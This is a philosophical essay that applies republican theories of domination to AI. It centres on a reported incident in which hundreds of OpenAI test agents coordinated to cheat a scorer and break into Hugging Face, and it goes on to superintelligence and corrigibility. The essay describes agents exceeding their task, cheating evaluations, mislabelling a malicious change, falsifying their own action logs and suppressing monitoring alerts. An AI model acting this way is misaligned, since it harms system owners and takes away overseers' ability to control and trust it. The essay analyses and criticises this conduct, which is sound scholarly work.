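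Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. List would not take this high proportion to show that they had no real choice, because people can be predictable and still choose. His friends can predict that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant, because he dislikes it, but he still chooses what to order.

List also discusses an objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks we shouldn't regard AI systems as acting on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. List answers that a system can make its own choices while it is active, even if a person has to start it. That seems right about Hugging Face, since OpenAI had started the agents but had given them a different target. It is less clear how far the agents were following orders from one another. A researcher told METR that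 OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some cases, so they may have taken messages on the board as instructions. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 seemed to be acting at least partly on an assignment. Agents with assignments still had a choice, however, because agents sometimes turned assignments down or argued about them.

None of this makes the agents morally responsible. List says that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral judgement, which most animals lack even though they choose what to do. Domination doesn't require that capacity. The gentle giant beside the village would have the villagers in his power even if he had no idea of right and wrong, as long as he knew what he could do and could refrain from doing it. So for a republican, List's modest kind of free will is enough for an agent to count as a possible dominator.

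### Seven hundred agents acting together

The agents divided the work of the attack among themselves, and METR thinks they achieved things together that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have done alone. If the 700 had a power that none of them had alone, it matters what kind of collective they were.

At the start, the agents were at most what Jaarte would call a diffuse collective. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them separately. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack were instances of the same research model, so their similar responses aren't surprising. Two agents set up separate message boards within about five hours, the second without knowing about the first.

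Once the agents could communicate, they began to solve their coordination problem. By 11 July, any agent that read the board knew that the others wanted information about the scorer and would share what they found. When one of them posted a way into Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects to take part. They were plainly a team during the attack. Just before it, they were close to being a latent team, like the white customers in Lovett and Pettit's café, each of whom could count on the rest for support.

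Whether the agents were also a group agent is less certain. A company is a group agent because it has a procedure for making consistent judgements and acting on them, even when its members disagree. The agents had the beginnings of such a procedure. Coordinators assigned work, and the agents who received it often passed parts of it on. Agents claimed ownership of shared files and could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from acting. When the owner of one important file went silent, another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when the countdown ended without a veto. The owner later returned and thanked the other agent.

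The procedure often failed, though. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and treated their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. Nobody had the authority to settle such disputes. The best-known coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the attack on Hugging Face wasn't mainly its project.

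List warns against counting every joint effort as a group agent. When workers go on strike, he says, the individual workers are still the ones acting, even if they share an intention. The 700 agents would count as a group agent only if something in their behaviour couldn't be explained by what each one knew, wanted and read on the board.

The pay vote in Pettit's worker-owned company suggests that the best evidence would be a case in which the board settled on a conclusion that most agents had reason to reject, and they acted on it anyway because it was the board's. One agent came fairly close. Others had asked it to give up its chance of passing for the sake of an experiment. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", then tried to put the experiment off for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another agent reminded it of its promise. But this shows only that it deferred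 to what other agents wanted, just as a soldier can obey an order that comes from a sergeant rather than from the army as a whole.

Another test is whether the collective could outlast its members, as a company does. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's leading coordinators, and the attack dwindled. The same would be expected of a team, though a company that lost most of its staff overnight would probably stop work too. METR also noticed a later wave of agents that rediscovered the board and took up the earlier agents' practice of signing messages to prove who had sent them. This wave might be the most useful evidence, but METR didn't study it.

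METR had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, so it left most of the reading to AI agents. It warns that the agents doing the reading may have made the original agents look better coordinated than they were.

On the present evidence, the 700 agents were a team for a few days. Pettit allows that a team with a shared plan can dominate, so they didn't have to be a group agent to do so. But if they weren't one, they had only the powers that the plan gave them, and they lost those powers when the team broke up.

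### What the agents could do to people

Breaking into a computer is interference in the republican sense only if it affects somebody's options. The agents did interfere, because they opened several private database records and private collections of files, and their owners could no longer decide who saw them. At least one agent also misrepresented a malicious change it was proposing by giving it an innocent-sounding description. For republicans, what the agents could have done matters as much as what they did.

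The clearest case of an AI agent holding dominating power is the one that could have deleted machines at Hugging Face. For a time it had the power to disrupt a service that many people used for their work. It knew this and decided not to use that power. For republicans, its restraint did not make the users free, just as a slave is not made free by having a kind master.

A smaller episode shows the same thing. An agent had got hold of an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be improper, so it asked the other agents for "CONSENT or VETO". One objected that the email would manipulate a real person, and the agent dropped the idea. This was a working check on the agent, but other agents applied it. The dataset's owner neither took part in the decision nor knew about it.

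However, the interests at stake were fairly limited. Pettit's basic liberties include owning property, which arguably covers control over one's own files, but power over one such choice is less serious than the domination of a person. A researcher who lost access to Hugging Face for a week might miss a deadline, but she could still speak her mind, change jobs and pay her rent. Hugging Face as a company had more to lose, though on List and Pettit's view a company's interests matter only insofar as they affect people's interests.

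The agents' knowledge also limits how many people they could have dominated, as it does for Pettit's mugger. The agents knew what systems they had entered. But they were looking for information about a test and probably gave little thought to most of the people whose data was stored there, though the dataset's owner was an exception.

The agents' power lasted about two days, from the afternoon of 11 July, when they got deep into Hugging Face's systems, to the 13th, when they lost access. They had no right to be there, and no law or custom required anyone to tolerate them. When Hugging Face discovered them, it could lock them out and ask other companies for help. Gädeke would call this power opportunistic, like a mugger's, and deny that it was domination. Pettit would accept that the agents dominated some people in some of their choices during that time.

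Pettit's answer seems better, because the case of the woman in the cellar shows that illegitimate power can be as complete as a slaveholder's. But even on his answer, the episode wasn't like slavery. Suppose instead that agents had taken over a hospital's only system for scheduling operations, and that nobody could remove them for a year. Patients and doctors would have had to do what the agents wanted, or guess what might please them. The agents would have had standing power over people's basic liberties, even if the whole country condemned it. The agents at Hugging Face didn't have such power, and METR found no sign that they sought it.

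### Treating the conduct as OpenAI's

All this assumes that the agents held the power. The alternative is that people at OpenAI held it and the agents were only a dangerous tool.

In *The Phantom Agent*, written before the break-in, Gervais and Nay defend a legal version of this view. They argue that an AI system doesn't need a mind to have intentions, because the law has never treated intent as a report on what goes on inside someone. In a famous American case, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because he had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent. So judges could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional where that served the purposes of the law.

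Gervais and Nay also reject the opposite idea, that AI systems should become legal persons. The European Parliament had suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" who would make good any damage they caused. Gervais and Nay think this is unnecessary because the law can already assign an agent's conduct to the person or firm behind it. Employers, for instance, are often liable for what their employees do at work. A company that uses software to make contracts is bound by those contracts even if nobody there has read them.

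This is persuasive as a proposal about who should pay, since OpenAI has money and lawyers and can change its practices, while its agents have no assets and stopped running long ago. But it doesn't settle who had the power. If a delivery driver takes a detour and runs someone over, his employer may have to pay, though the driver was at the wheel. Slave law could likewise have made a plantation owner pay for everything his overseer did, and the slaves would still have been in the overseer's power as well as the owner's. Gervais and Nay can accept this, because they call AI systems "non-personal agents" and concede that people may not have intended what the systems do.

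California has taken a similar route. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack and other incidents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards they needed. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

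The suit's complaint is about what OpenAI did before the attack, when it built and ran agents that it allegedly knew could behave this way. The complaint doesn't depend on OpenAI having wanted the attack, or on the agents being mere tools. A republican can make the same complaint without deciding whether the agents dominated anyone, because OpenAI was itself an agent with its own power.

### Who could stop the agents

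OpenAI could stop its agents, at least in principle. In early July it had paused some tests when agents caused a breakdown in one of its internal systems, and it approved a restart on July 7. After the attack, it deactivated the research model that most of the agents ran on. One might conclude that the agents never had real power, because they could act only as long as OpenAI let them.

That would be true only if OpenAI would have stopped them when they tried to interfere with someone, and in July it didn't stop them in time. An off switch is a weak check if the people who hold it don't know when to use it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR did not assess the company's safeguards, and it doesn't know why so many agents stopped on 12 July. According to Boone, the suit also cites a later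 report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

Suppose, though, that the switch had worked perfectly, and that OpenAI would have noticed and halted any straying agent within a minute. The agents would then have had very little power over Hugging Face's users, but the users would have been safe only because OpenAI chose to protect them. Similarly, a man whose fierce dog always obeys him can keep his neighbours safe from it, but he can also set it on them. On Pettit's view, people are free of a power only if they share control of it, and nobody outside OpenAI shared control of the switch.

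So better control by the developer can move power from the agents to the developer without making anyone else freer. If the agents do whatever OpenAI wants, they are its instruments, as the fraud software was Uber's. If they don't, they may have power of their own, though OpenAI still decides whether to run them. If no one could halt a system, no one would control what it does or whether it runs.

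Even so, OpenAI may not have dominated the users of Hugging Face in July, because Pettit requires a dominator to know of its power, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew during the attack that its agents had got in. If no one did, the company was like the woman who had unknowingly inherited her neighbour's debt. But OpenAI did know that it could run thousands of agents that were good at breaking into computers. It could have aimed them at almost anyone, and it still can. That is a standing power, which doesn't depend on another test going wrong.

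The law limits this power, since anyone at OpenAI who ordered an attack on another company would be committing a crime. For Lovett that might be enough, if the authorities reliably enforced the law. But they can't enforce rules about agents they don't know about. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to describe all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If this is true, the public's check on OpenAI depended largely on what the company chose to disclose.

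Hugging Face had its own check on the agents and used it by locking them out, which it could do because it employs people who understand computer security. A small charity might not have noticed the same intruders for months. The people whose data Hugging Face held had even less control, because they had to rely on the company to find the agents, on OpenAI to turn them off, and on officials to find out afterwards what had happened.

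A more republican arrangement would give some of this power to people outside the developer. A regulator that answers to voters could have the right to inspect and halt tests of dangerous agents. Developers could have to report every loss of control, and companies whose systems agents had entered could have a right to see the records. OpenAI could then no longer decide alone what it does. This wouldn't let every user of Hugging Face make that decision, but Pettit doesn't ask for that.

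### List's two conditions for high-stakes use

List proposes that regulators allow an autonomous AI system in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself a moral agent, fit to be held responsible for what it does, or if its legal representatives take full responsibility, backed if necessary by assets or insurance. He wants to prevent companies from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it".

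List's worry comes from corporate disasters. In 1987 a ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank in the English Channel and killed almost 200 people. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm, and they didn't treat the company as responsible either. List fears that AI systems will produce more such gaps in responsibility, because a system may do harm even when everyone who built and ran it was careful.

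The attack on Hugging Face may not have left a gap of this kind. List says that people share responsibility for an AI system's actions if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. OpenAI designed its agents and approved the test. If Bonta is right about what the company knew, ordinary responsibility covers much of the harm. If OpenAI took every reasonable precaution, ordinary responsibility covers less of it, and List's conditions matter more.

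According to List, a moral agent can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to that judgement. It must also have the information it needs to judge, and control over what it does. OpenAI's agents met part of this standard. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. But these judgements rarely changed what they did. METR searched its records and found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human being, none of which did so.

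Even if engineers could build an AI system with a full capacity for moral judgement, this would only make it fit to be blamed, and it could still do wrong, as human burglars do. List sees two ways to build such a system, by programming moral rules into it or by training it on examples of good decisions. He thinks rules are easier to check but hard to write down, while examples may capture human judgement better but make it harder to know in advance what the system will do. He also mentions a proposal to fit AI systems with something like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct their decisions. The recorder would have to be out of the agent's reach, because about 7 per cent of the OpenAI agents METR studied had managed to falsify some entries in the records of their own actions, though METR found only small trials of this.

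The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collectives can be morally responsible. If they are right, only the transfer of liability is left. But Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes on autonomous weapons, thinks a transfer may be unfair, because an officer who orders the use of such a weapon could be held responsible for acts he had no control over. This objection is weaker against a company that profits from the system and can decide not to run it. List suggests strict liability for such cases, meaning the owner pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault.

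List's article also includes a reply from an anonymous referee, who doubts that the system needs to be a moral agent. In negligence law, courts ask whether someone behaved as a reasonable person would have, regardless of what they were thinking. A court could ask the same about an AI agent, and if it had behaved unreasonably while serving its owner's purposes, the owner would be liable, much as an employer is for an employee. This would close the gap without anyone having to build an AI system that is a moral agent. List acknowledges the possibility and leaves it open. Gervais and Nay later reached much the same position.

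The reply suggests that List's first condition isn't needed to find someone to pay, but it doesn't show that payment is enough. A slaveholder who paid fair compensation for every injury would still have been a master. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 million from a test that has a one-in-ten chance of doing $20 million of damage to strangers. Full liability costs it $2 million on average, so it still expects to come out $3 million ahead and will run the test. The strangers will be compensated if the test harms them, but nobody will have asked them whether they wanted to take the risk.

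For a republican, the most valuable part of List's proposal is that a developer would need permission, though he hardly discusses this requirement. If a public authority can refuse a licence, the developer no longer decides alone which risks other people run. How much control this gives those people depends on whether they can influence the authority. Voters in California can replace their attorney general, but many people who keep their work on Hugging Face live in other countries and have no vote there.

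## A benevolent superintelligence: power that is never abused

Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out, and OpenAI could switch them off. People might be unable to lock out or switch off a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said such machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak later welcomed the prospect of becoming "the family pet".

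Many people who fear superintelligence hope to make it friendly, meaning well disposed towards humans. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that a friendly superintelligence would still take away our freedom. Its relationship to us would be like a kind owner's to a dog, and republicans hold that slaves with a kind master are still unfree.

The case also tests the republican theory. Any real slaveholder might lose his temper one day, so it is hard to tell whether his slaves object to his power or to the risk that he will abuse it. If engineers could build a machine that was certain never to abuse its power, people could object only to the power itself.

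### Sparrow's argument

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in steps that come to this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

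Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's hospitals, banks and power stations, and nearly everyone lives better than before. A surgeon decides to give up medicine and paint, though she is a much better surgeon than painter. The machine could freeze her savings or cancel her lease, but it lets her quit. On Berlin's view she is free to paint, but on the republican view she paints only with the machine's permission, and everyone else in the country depends on its permission too.

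Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to land safely. They would not board if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived. If Sparrow is right, a friendly superintelligence is like that hijacking, and people can refuse to build one without first working out the odds of a catastrophe. Luck adds that this assumes the alternatives are no worse. Someone with a disease that only a superintelligence could cure might still choose to build one.

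### Good intentions and consultation

One reply to Sparrow is that a friendly machine would interfere only in our interests, but somebody has to decide what those interests are. If the machine stops the surgeon from leaving medicine because it concludes she will regret it, it acts on its own view of her good. It may well know better than she does, but she still has no control over it. Luck quotes Pettit, who calls this kind of paternalism "an exemplar of domination".

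Pettit's 2026 paper lists three powers by which a state could dominate its citizens: keeping them inside its borders, treating some of them worse than others, and imposing whatever uniform laws it likes. A machine that cared equally about everyone would not use the second power to single out the surgeon, but it could still use the third to forbid all surgeons to change careers, because patients need them.

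Another reply is that a friendly machine would ask people what they want and then help them get it, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. Sparrow answers that a government must not only listen but also be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens can stop it if its reasons fail to convince them, and overthrow it as a last resort. He doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

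This answer follows Pettit's account of democracy. According to Simpson, Pettit thinks a state would still dominate its citizens if they had equal influence over it only because it allowed them to, so they must be able to resist it. A superintelligence might hold a referendum every week and carry out every result, but if it could cancel the referendums whenever it liked, the voters would be in the same position as the surgeon.

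### A machine that will not interfere and a machine that cannot

Engineers might instead build the machine so that it never wants to interfere with us or change its own motives. Sparrow replies that it could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would remain subject to its whims. He thinks we would be free only if the machine could not act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine.

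In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit writes that only "external checks" can contain one person's domination of another. These checks must remove the option of interfering, replace it, or "put it cognitively off the menu". Someone's belief that interfering would be wrong is not enough, because people sometimes act against their beliefs out of weakness or malice. In 2008 Pettit made an exception for an internal check that disables a person, such as a phobia.

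Suppose a landlord is so terrified of courtrooms that he can't start eviction proceedings even when he is furious with a tenant. His fear is in his head, but it stops him even when he wants to evict, as a locked door would. Kindness, by contrast, would protect the tenant only as long as the landlord stayed kind.

The surgeon's position would therefore depend on how the machine works.

| The machine | Why it lets her paint | What would happen if it wanted to stop her | Does it dominate her? |
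|---|---|---|---|
| Has good intentions | It wishes her well, though its wishes could change | It would stop her | Yes |
| Has fixed motives | It can never come to want to stop her | It would stop her | Disputed |
| Has a working block | Something outside its control prevents it from acting against her | It would try and fail | No, as long as the block holds |

The machine with fixed motives is the hard case, and Pettit's writings support either answer. In his 2026 paper, he says that a person can be dominated by an agent that could interfere "did their will turn in that direction". By that test, the machine dominates the surgeon, because only its motives protect her. But Pettit also treats the chance that a dangerous agent will one day appear as a mere risk. If this machine can never want to stop the surgeon, she faces only that kind of risk, because the danger is that a different or damaged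 machine will stop her.

Fixed motives also remove much of what was wrong with the slave's position. He had to study his master's moods because his life depended on them. The surgeon would have no reason to flatter the machine or fear annoying it, because nothing could turn it against her. Pettit says people in another's power have two grounds for concern, the probability of interference and the power itself. With truly fixed motives, the probability is zero, and it is hard to see in what sense the machine has power if it can never choose to use it. So Sparrow seems to be wrong about this machine, if anyone could build it.

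A kindly slaveholder could not claim the same excuse. He may be very unlikely to turn cruel, but he still can, and the people around him know of other slaveholders who did.

Much also depends on what the motives are. A machine with a fixed desire to promote people's welfare would still stop the surgeon whenever it judged that her welfare required it. That judgement could change from one day to the next, so she would again depend on the machine. She would be safe only if it could never want to interfere with her except on terms that she and others controlled. Engineers trying to build a friendly machine would probably aim for the desire to promote welfare, since that is what friendliness ordinarily means.

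### Whether design by humans is an external check

A check on the machine is external if someone other than the machine can hold the machine to it now. The machine's motives would not be an external check merely because human engineers had instilled them. A slaveholder whose parents brought him up to hate cruelty got his kindness from other people, but his slaves still depend on it.

The woman with the locked drinks cabinet stayed in control because she had set the terms and could have the key back at a day's notice. People would be in a similar position if they could change a superintelligence's aims at a year's notice and it could not stop them. If nobody could ever change its aims, its designers would have made one choice and then lost control, and their grandchildren would not have made even that choice.

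Lovett and Pettit note that some republicans accept control of a power by allies of the people subject to it, or by well-designed laws, instead of by those people themselves. On that view, permanently building limits into a superintelligence might be enough to prevent domination, provided the limits would hold whatever the machine came to prefer. Pettit's own view requires living people to have a share in directing the machine.

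Humanity as a whole would not design the machine either. Suppose 200 engineers at one company choose the motives of a machine that will affect eight billion people. If the company can still change those motives, it has power over everyone else through the machine, as Uber has power over drivers through its software. If the company can't change them, its engineers are like the dead legislator in Blunt's thought experiment, whose laws automatons still enforce. The surgeon has no control in either case.

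### Whether something with fixed desires is an agent

Sparrow suggests that a machine with built-in limits on what it can want may not be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. This creates a difficulty for his own argument, because on the usual republican view a machine that is not an agent cannot dominate anyone, however powerful it is. People living under it could at most complain of being dominated by its builders or other people.

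Luck thinks the doubt goes too far. Most people are unable to want to torture a child for fun, perhaps because of their biology or upbringing, but nobody concludes that they aren't agents. Luck allows that someone who was unable to form many more desires might not count as an agent. Pettit's definition of agency doesn't suggest this, since it doesn't require the ability to adopt new goals. Even his group of lifeguards, which has one aim and a few drills, counts as an agent.

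So a superintelligence with fixed motives would probably be an agent. If it didn't dominate the surgeon, that would be because it lacked the power to interfere with her at will. But it could still dominate people through other powers it might have. For example, a machine that could never want to block her career might be free to decide whether her town or the next one gets a new hospital.

### Luck's comparison with God

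Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument, if it works, also gives us reason not to want God to exist. To avoid relying on any one religion, Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account of God. Swinburne's God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, meaning that nothing irrational influences what God does. Such a being would always know the best action and do it, so its goodness follows from its knowledge and freedom. Luck's God need never intervene in the world, as long as it could.

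Luck then looks for a difference that would let Sparrow object to the machine but not to God, and finds none in four places:

- **Goodness.** A perfectly good God would interfere only for good reasons, but people would have no more control over God than over a friendly machine.
- **Checks.** God might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed.
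- **Agency.** God cannot have immoral desires, yet people who believe in God still think of God as an agent.
- **Equality.** Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

Luck concludes that anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe it, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

But someone can want God to exist and still regret being in God's power. They might, for example, hope for justice after death and think it outweighs the badness of being dominated. Luck's comparison is therefore evidence against the claim that domination outweighs every possible benefit, but it doesn't show that there is nothing bad about domination.

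The argument also moves too quickly from not wanting to be in something's power to not wanting it to exist. Luck imagines a benevolent alien civilisation that could interfere with us but would do so only when that was right, and rightly thinks it would be suspect to wish that they didn't exist. But republicans who want to free a slave wish only that his master had no power over him, not that the master didn't exist. We could be glad that the aliens existed and still wish that we could defend ourselves against them. An all-powerful God can't be separated from God's power in this way, but engineers can choose to build a less powerful machine or connect it to fewer things.

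Luck also finds some support in Pettit. In *Republicanism*, Pettit worries that his proposals for limiting private and public power may be an unattainable wish list. He writes that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a republic. Luck takes this to suggest that Pettit's instincts may conflict with Sparrow's, though he allows that the phrase may only be a figure of speech.

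The remark gives little support to the idea of a benevolent ruler. Pettit was asking whether ordinary people are good enough to keep a system of checks going. An incorruptible machine might make an excellent tax inspector in such a republic, but citizens would still be able to overrule or dismiss it. Pettit never suggests that good enough inspectors would make the checks unnecessary.

### Whether the lost freedom would be bad

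Luck's other answer to Sparrow is to deny that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures in which a superintelligence helps people transform themselves and they become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack.

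The second future is plainly better. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as possible under a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so.

But this example shows only that someone should be able to stop humans from committing an atrocity, not that whoever stops them must be beyond their control. Courts stop people from committing murder, and Pettit doesn't think that courts dominate would-be murderers who have an equal share in controlling the law. The humans in Luck's story are also trying to dominate the aliens, so a republican has good reason to want a check on them. Ideally, humans and aliens would share control of that check. If that were impossible, a republican might accept an uncontrolled machine as the lesser evil, but humans would still have lost some freedom.

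Luck goes further and says that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent, our loss of freedom would not make it bad, though something else might. He isn't confident that it would be that kind of agent. People would have to judge this before giving it power, because they might be unable to correct a mistake afterwards.

He compares the machine to a parent, following the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that children couldn't get the care and intimacy they need if parents had no unchecked power over them, so parents should dominate their children, though as little as possible. Pettit accepts part of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that without a state, caring parents dominate their children as much as uncaring ones do.

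However, parental power has two limits that a superintelligence's power might lack. Children grow up, and courts can remove them from abusive parents. Luck grants that adults differ from children, and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. That gives no reason to think it would be permissible to dominate a whole population of adults indefinitely.

Some feminist philosophers would reject Sparrow's argument at an earlier step. Marilyn Friedman and Eva Kittay, whom the encyclopedia discusses, worry that Pettit's theory treats every carer as a threat. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, but it seems wrong to say she dominates her patient. Friedman suggests that only actual or attempted interference dominates, so a machine that never interfered would dominate nobody. Victoria Costa replies that a woman who avoids her husband's violence by constantly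 placating him would then count as undominated too. Costa's reply is convincing about the wife, and it also applies to the surgeon, who would have reason to placate the machine if it merely has good intentions.

### When the gap in ability gives the power

Republicans usually respond to unchecked power by reforming institutions to limit what officials may do, let people appeal, and make officials replaceable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this response "loses its target" when the power comes from a gap in ability. A better governor can take over the office of a bad one, but no change to the office would make a superintelligence less capable than its overseers.

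Rost reaches this conclusion about a fairly favourable case. The machine has a limited task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty, and it tries to do its job. Human institutions have the right to overrule or dissolve it, and it needs them to renew its authority at set intervals. Even so, Rost thinks people might be unable to use their right to overrule it.

A central bank's economists know far more than most legislators, but legislators can still oversee the bank. Anyone can see whether inflation is near the target, and legislators can question the governor, hire economists of their own, and change the bank's instructions. If the bank hides its reasoning, they can still judge its results and refuse to reappoint the governor. Rost argues that with a superintelligence these checks would fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work. For example,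 if it said that its advice had prevented a war, people might be unable to tell whether there would otherwise have been one.

Rost also asks how a superintelligence could be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. It might value being corrected, or it might accept correction because keeping people's trust is useful to it. Otherwise, it would have to be unable to escape correction, either because its constraints hold however clever it is or because its abilities are limited. Nobody has shown that such constraints would work on a superintelligence, and limited abilities would conflict with the assumption that it is superintelligent.

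For republicans, these routes are not equally good. A machine that accepts shutdown because it wants to or finds it useful is restraining itself. Rome made a similar distinction when it appointed dictators for emergencies. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, which showed his good character. The law limited him to six months, and that limit was supposed to hold for dictators of worse character too. As Rost notes, the limit depended on Romans being able to enforce it.

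Rost conflates a gap in understanding with a gap in strength, but one can exist without the other. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning may still be able to refuse the operation, so people don't always have to understand a power to control it. The gap in strength matters more for domination. If the patient says no and the surgeon can operate anyway, the patient has no control, however clearly the surgeon explains the procedure.

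Superior intelligence doesn't automatically give power over people. A brilliant person locked in a cell has little of it, and a superintelligence that could only answer chemists' questions could not freeze a painter's savings. Institutions can therefore still decide what to connect a superintelligence to, and whether anyone may build it. But deceiving or manipulating people also counts as interference. Friedman observed that a persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings, and compared with a superintelligence, almost everyone might be gullible. A machine that could only talk might persuade its guards to give it the powers it lacked.

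Rost says that the case calls for new theory, because Pettit never had to explain how people could contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are. But Pettit's existing theory is enough to judge the case. If people can't make their objections count, they have no control, and an agent that can interfere with them at will dominates them. The theory lacks a remedy for people who already live under such a machine.

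Rost raises the possibility that several superintelligences with different aims could check each other. Republicans who accept protection by allies might welcome this, but the people living under these systems would be like Simpson's slave with three masters, safe only until two of the masters joined forces. OpenAI's agents coordinated even though the company had meant to keep them apart.

The surgeon would have more control if she could call on one of the machines against another, as a citizen can hire a lawyer to sue the government. Her machine would have to take her case even when it thought she was wrong, and something other than goodwill would have to make the others obey the result.
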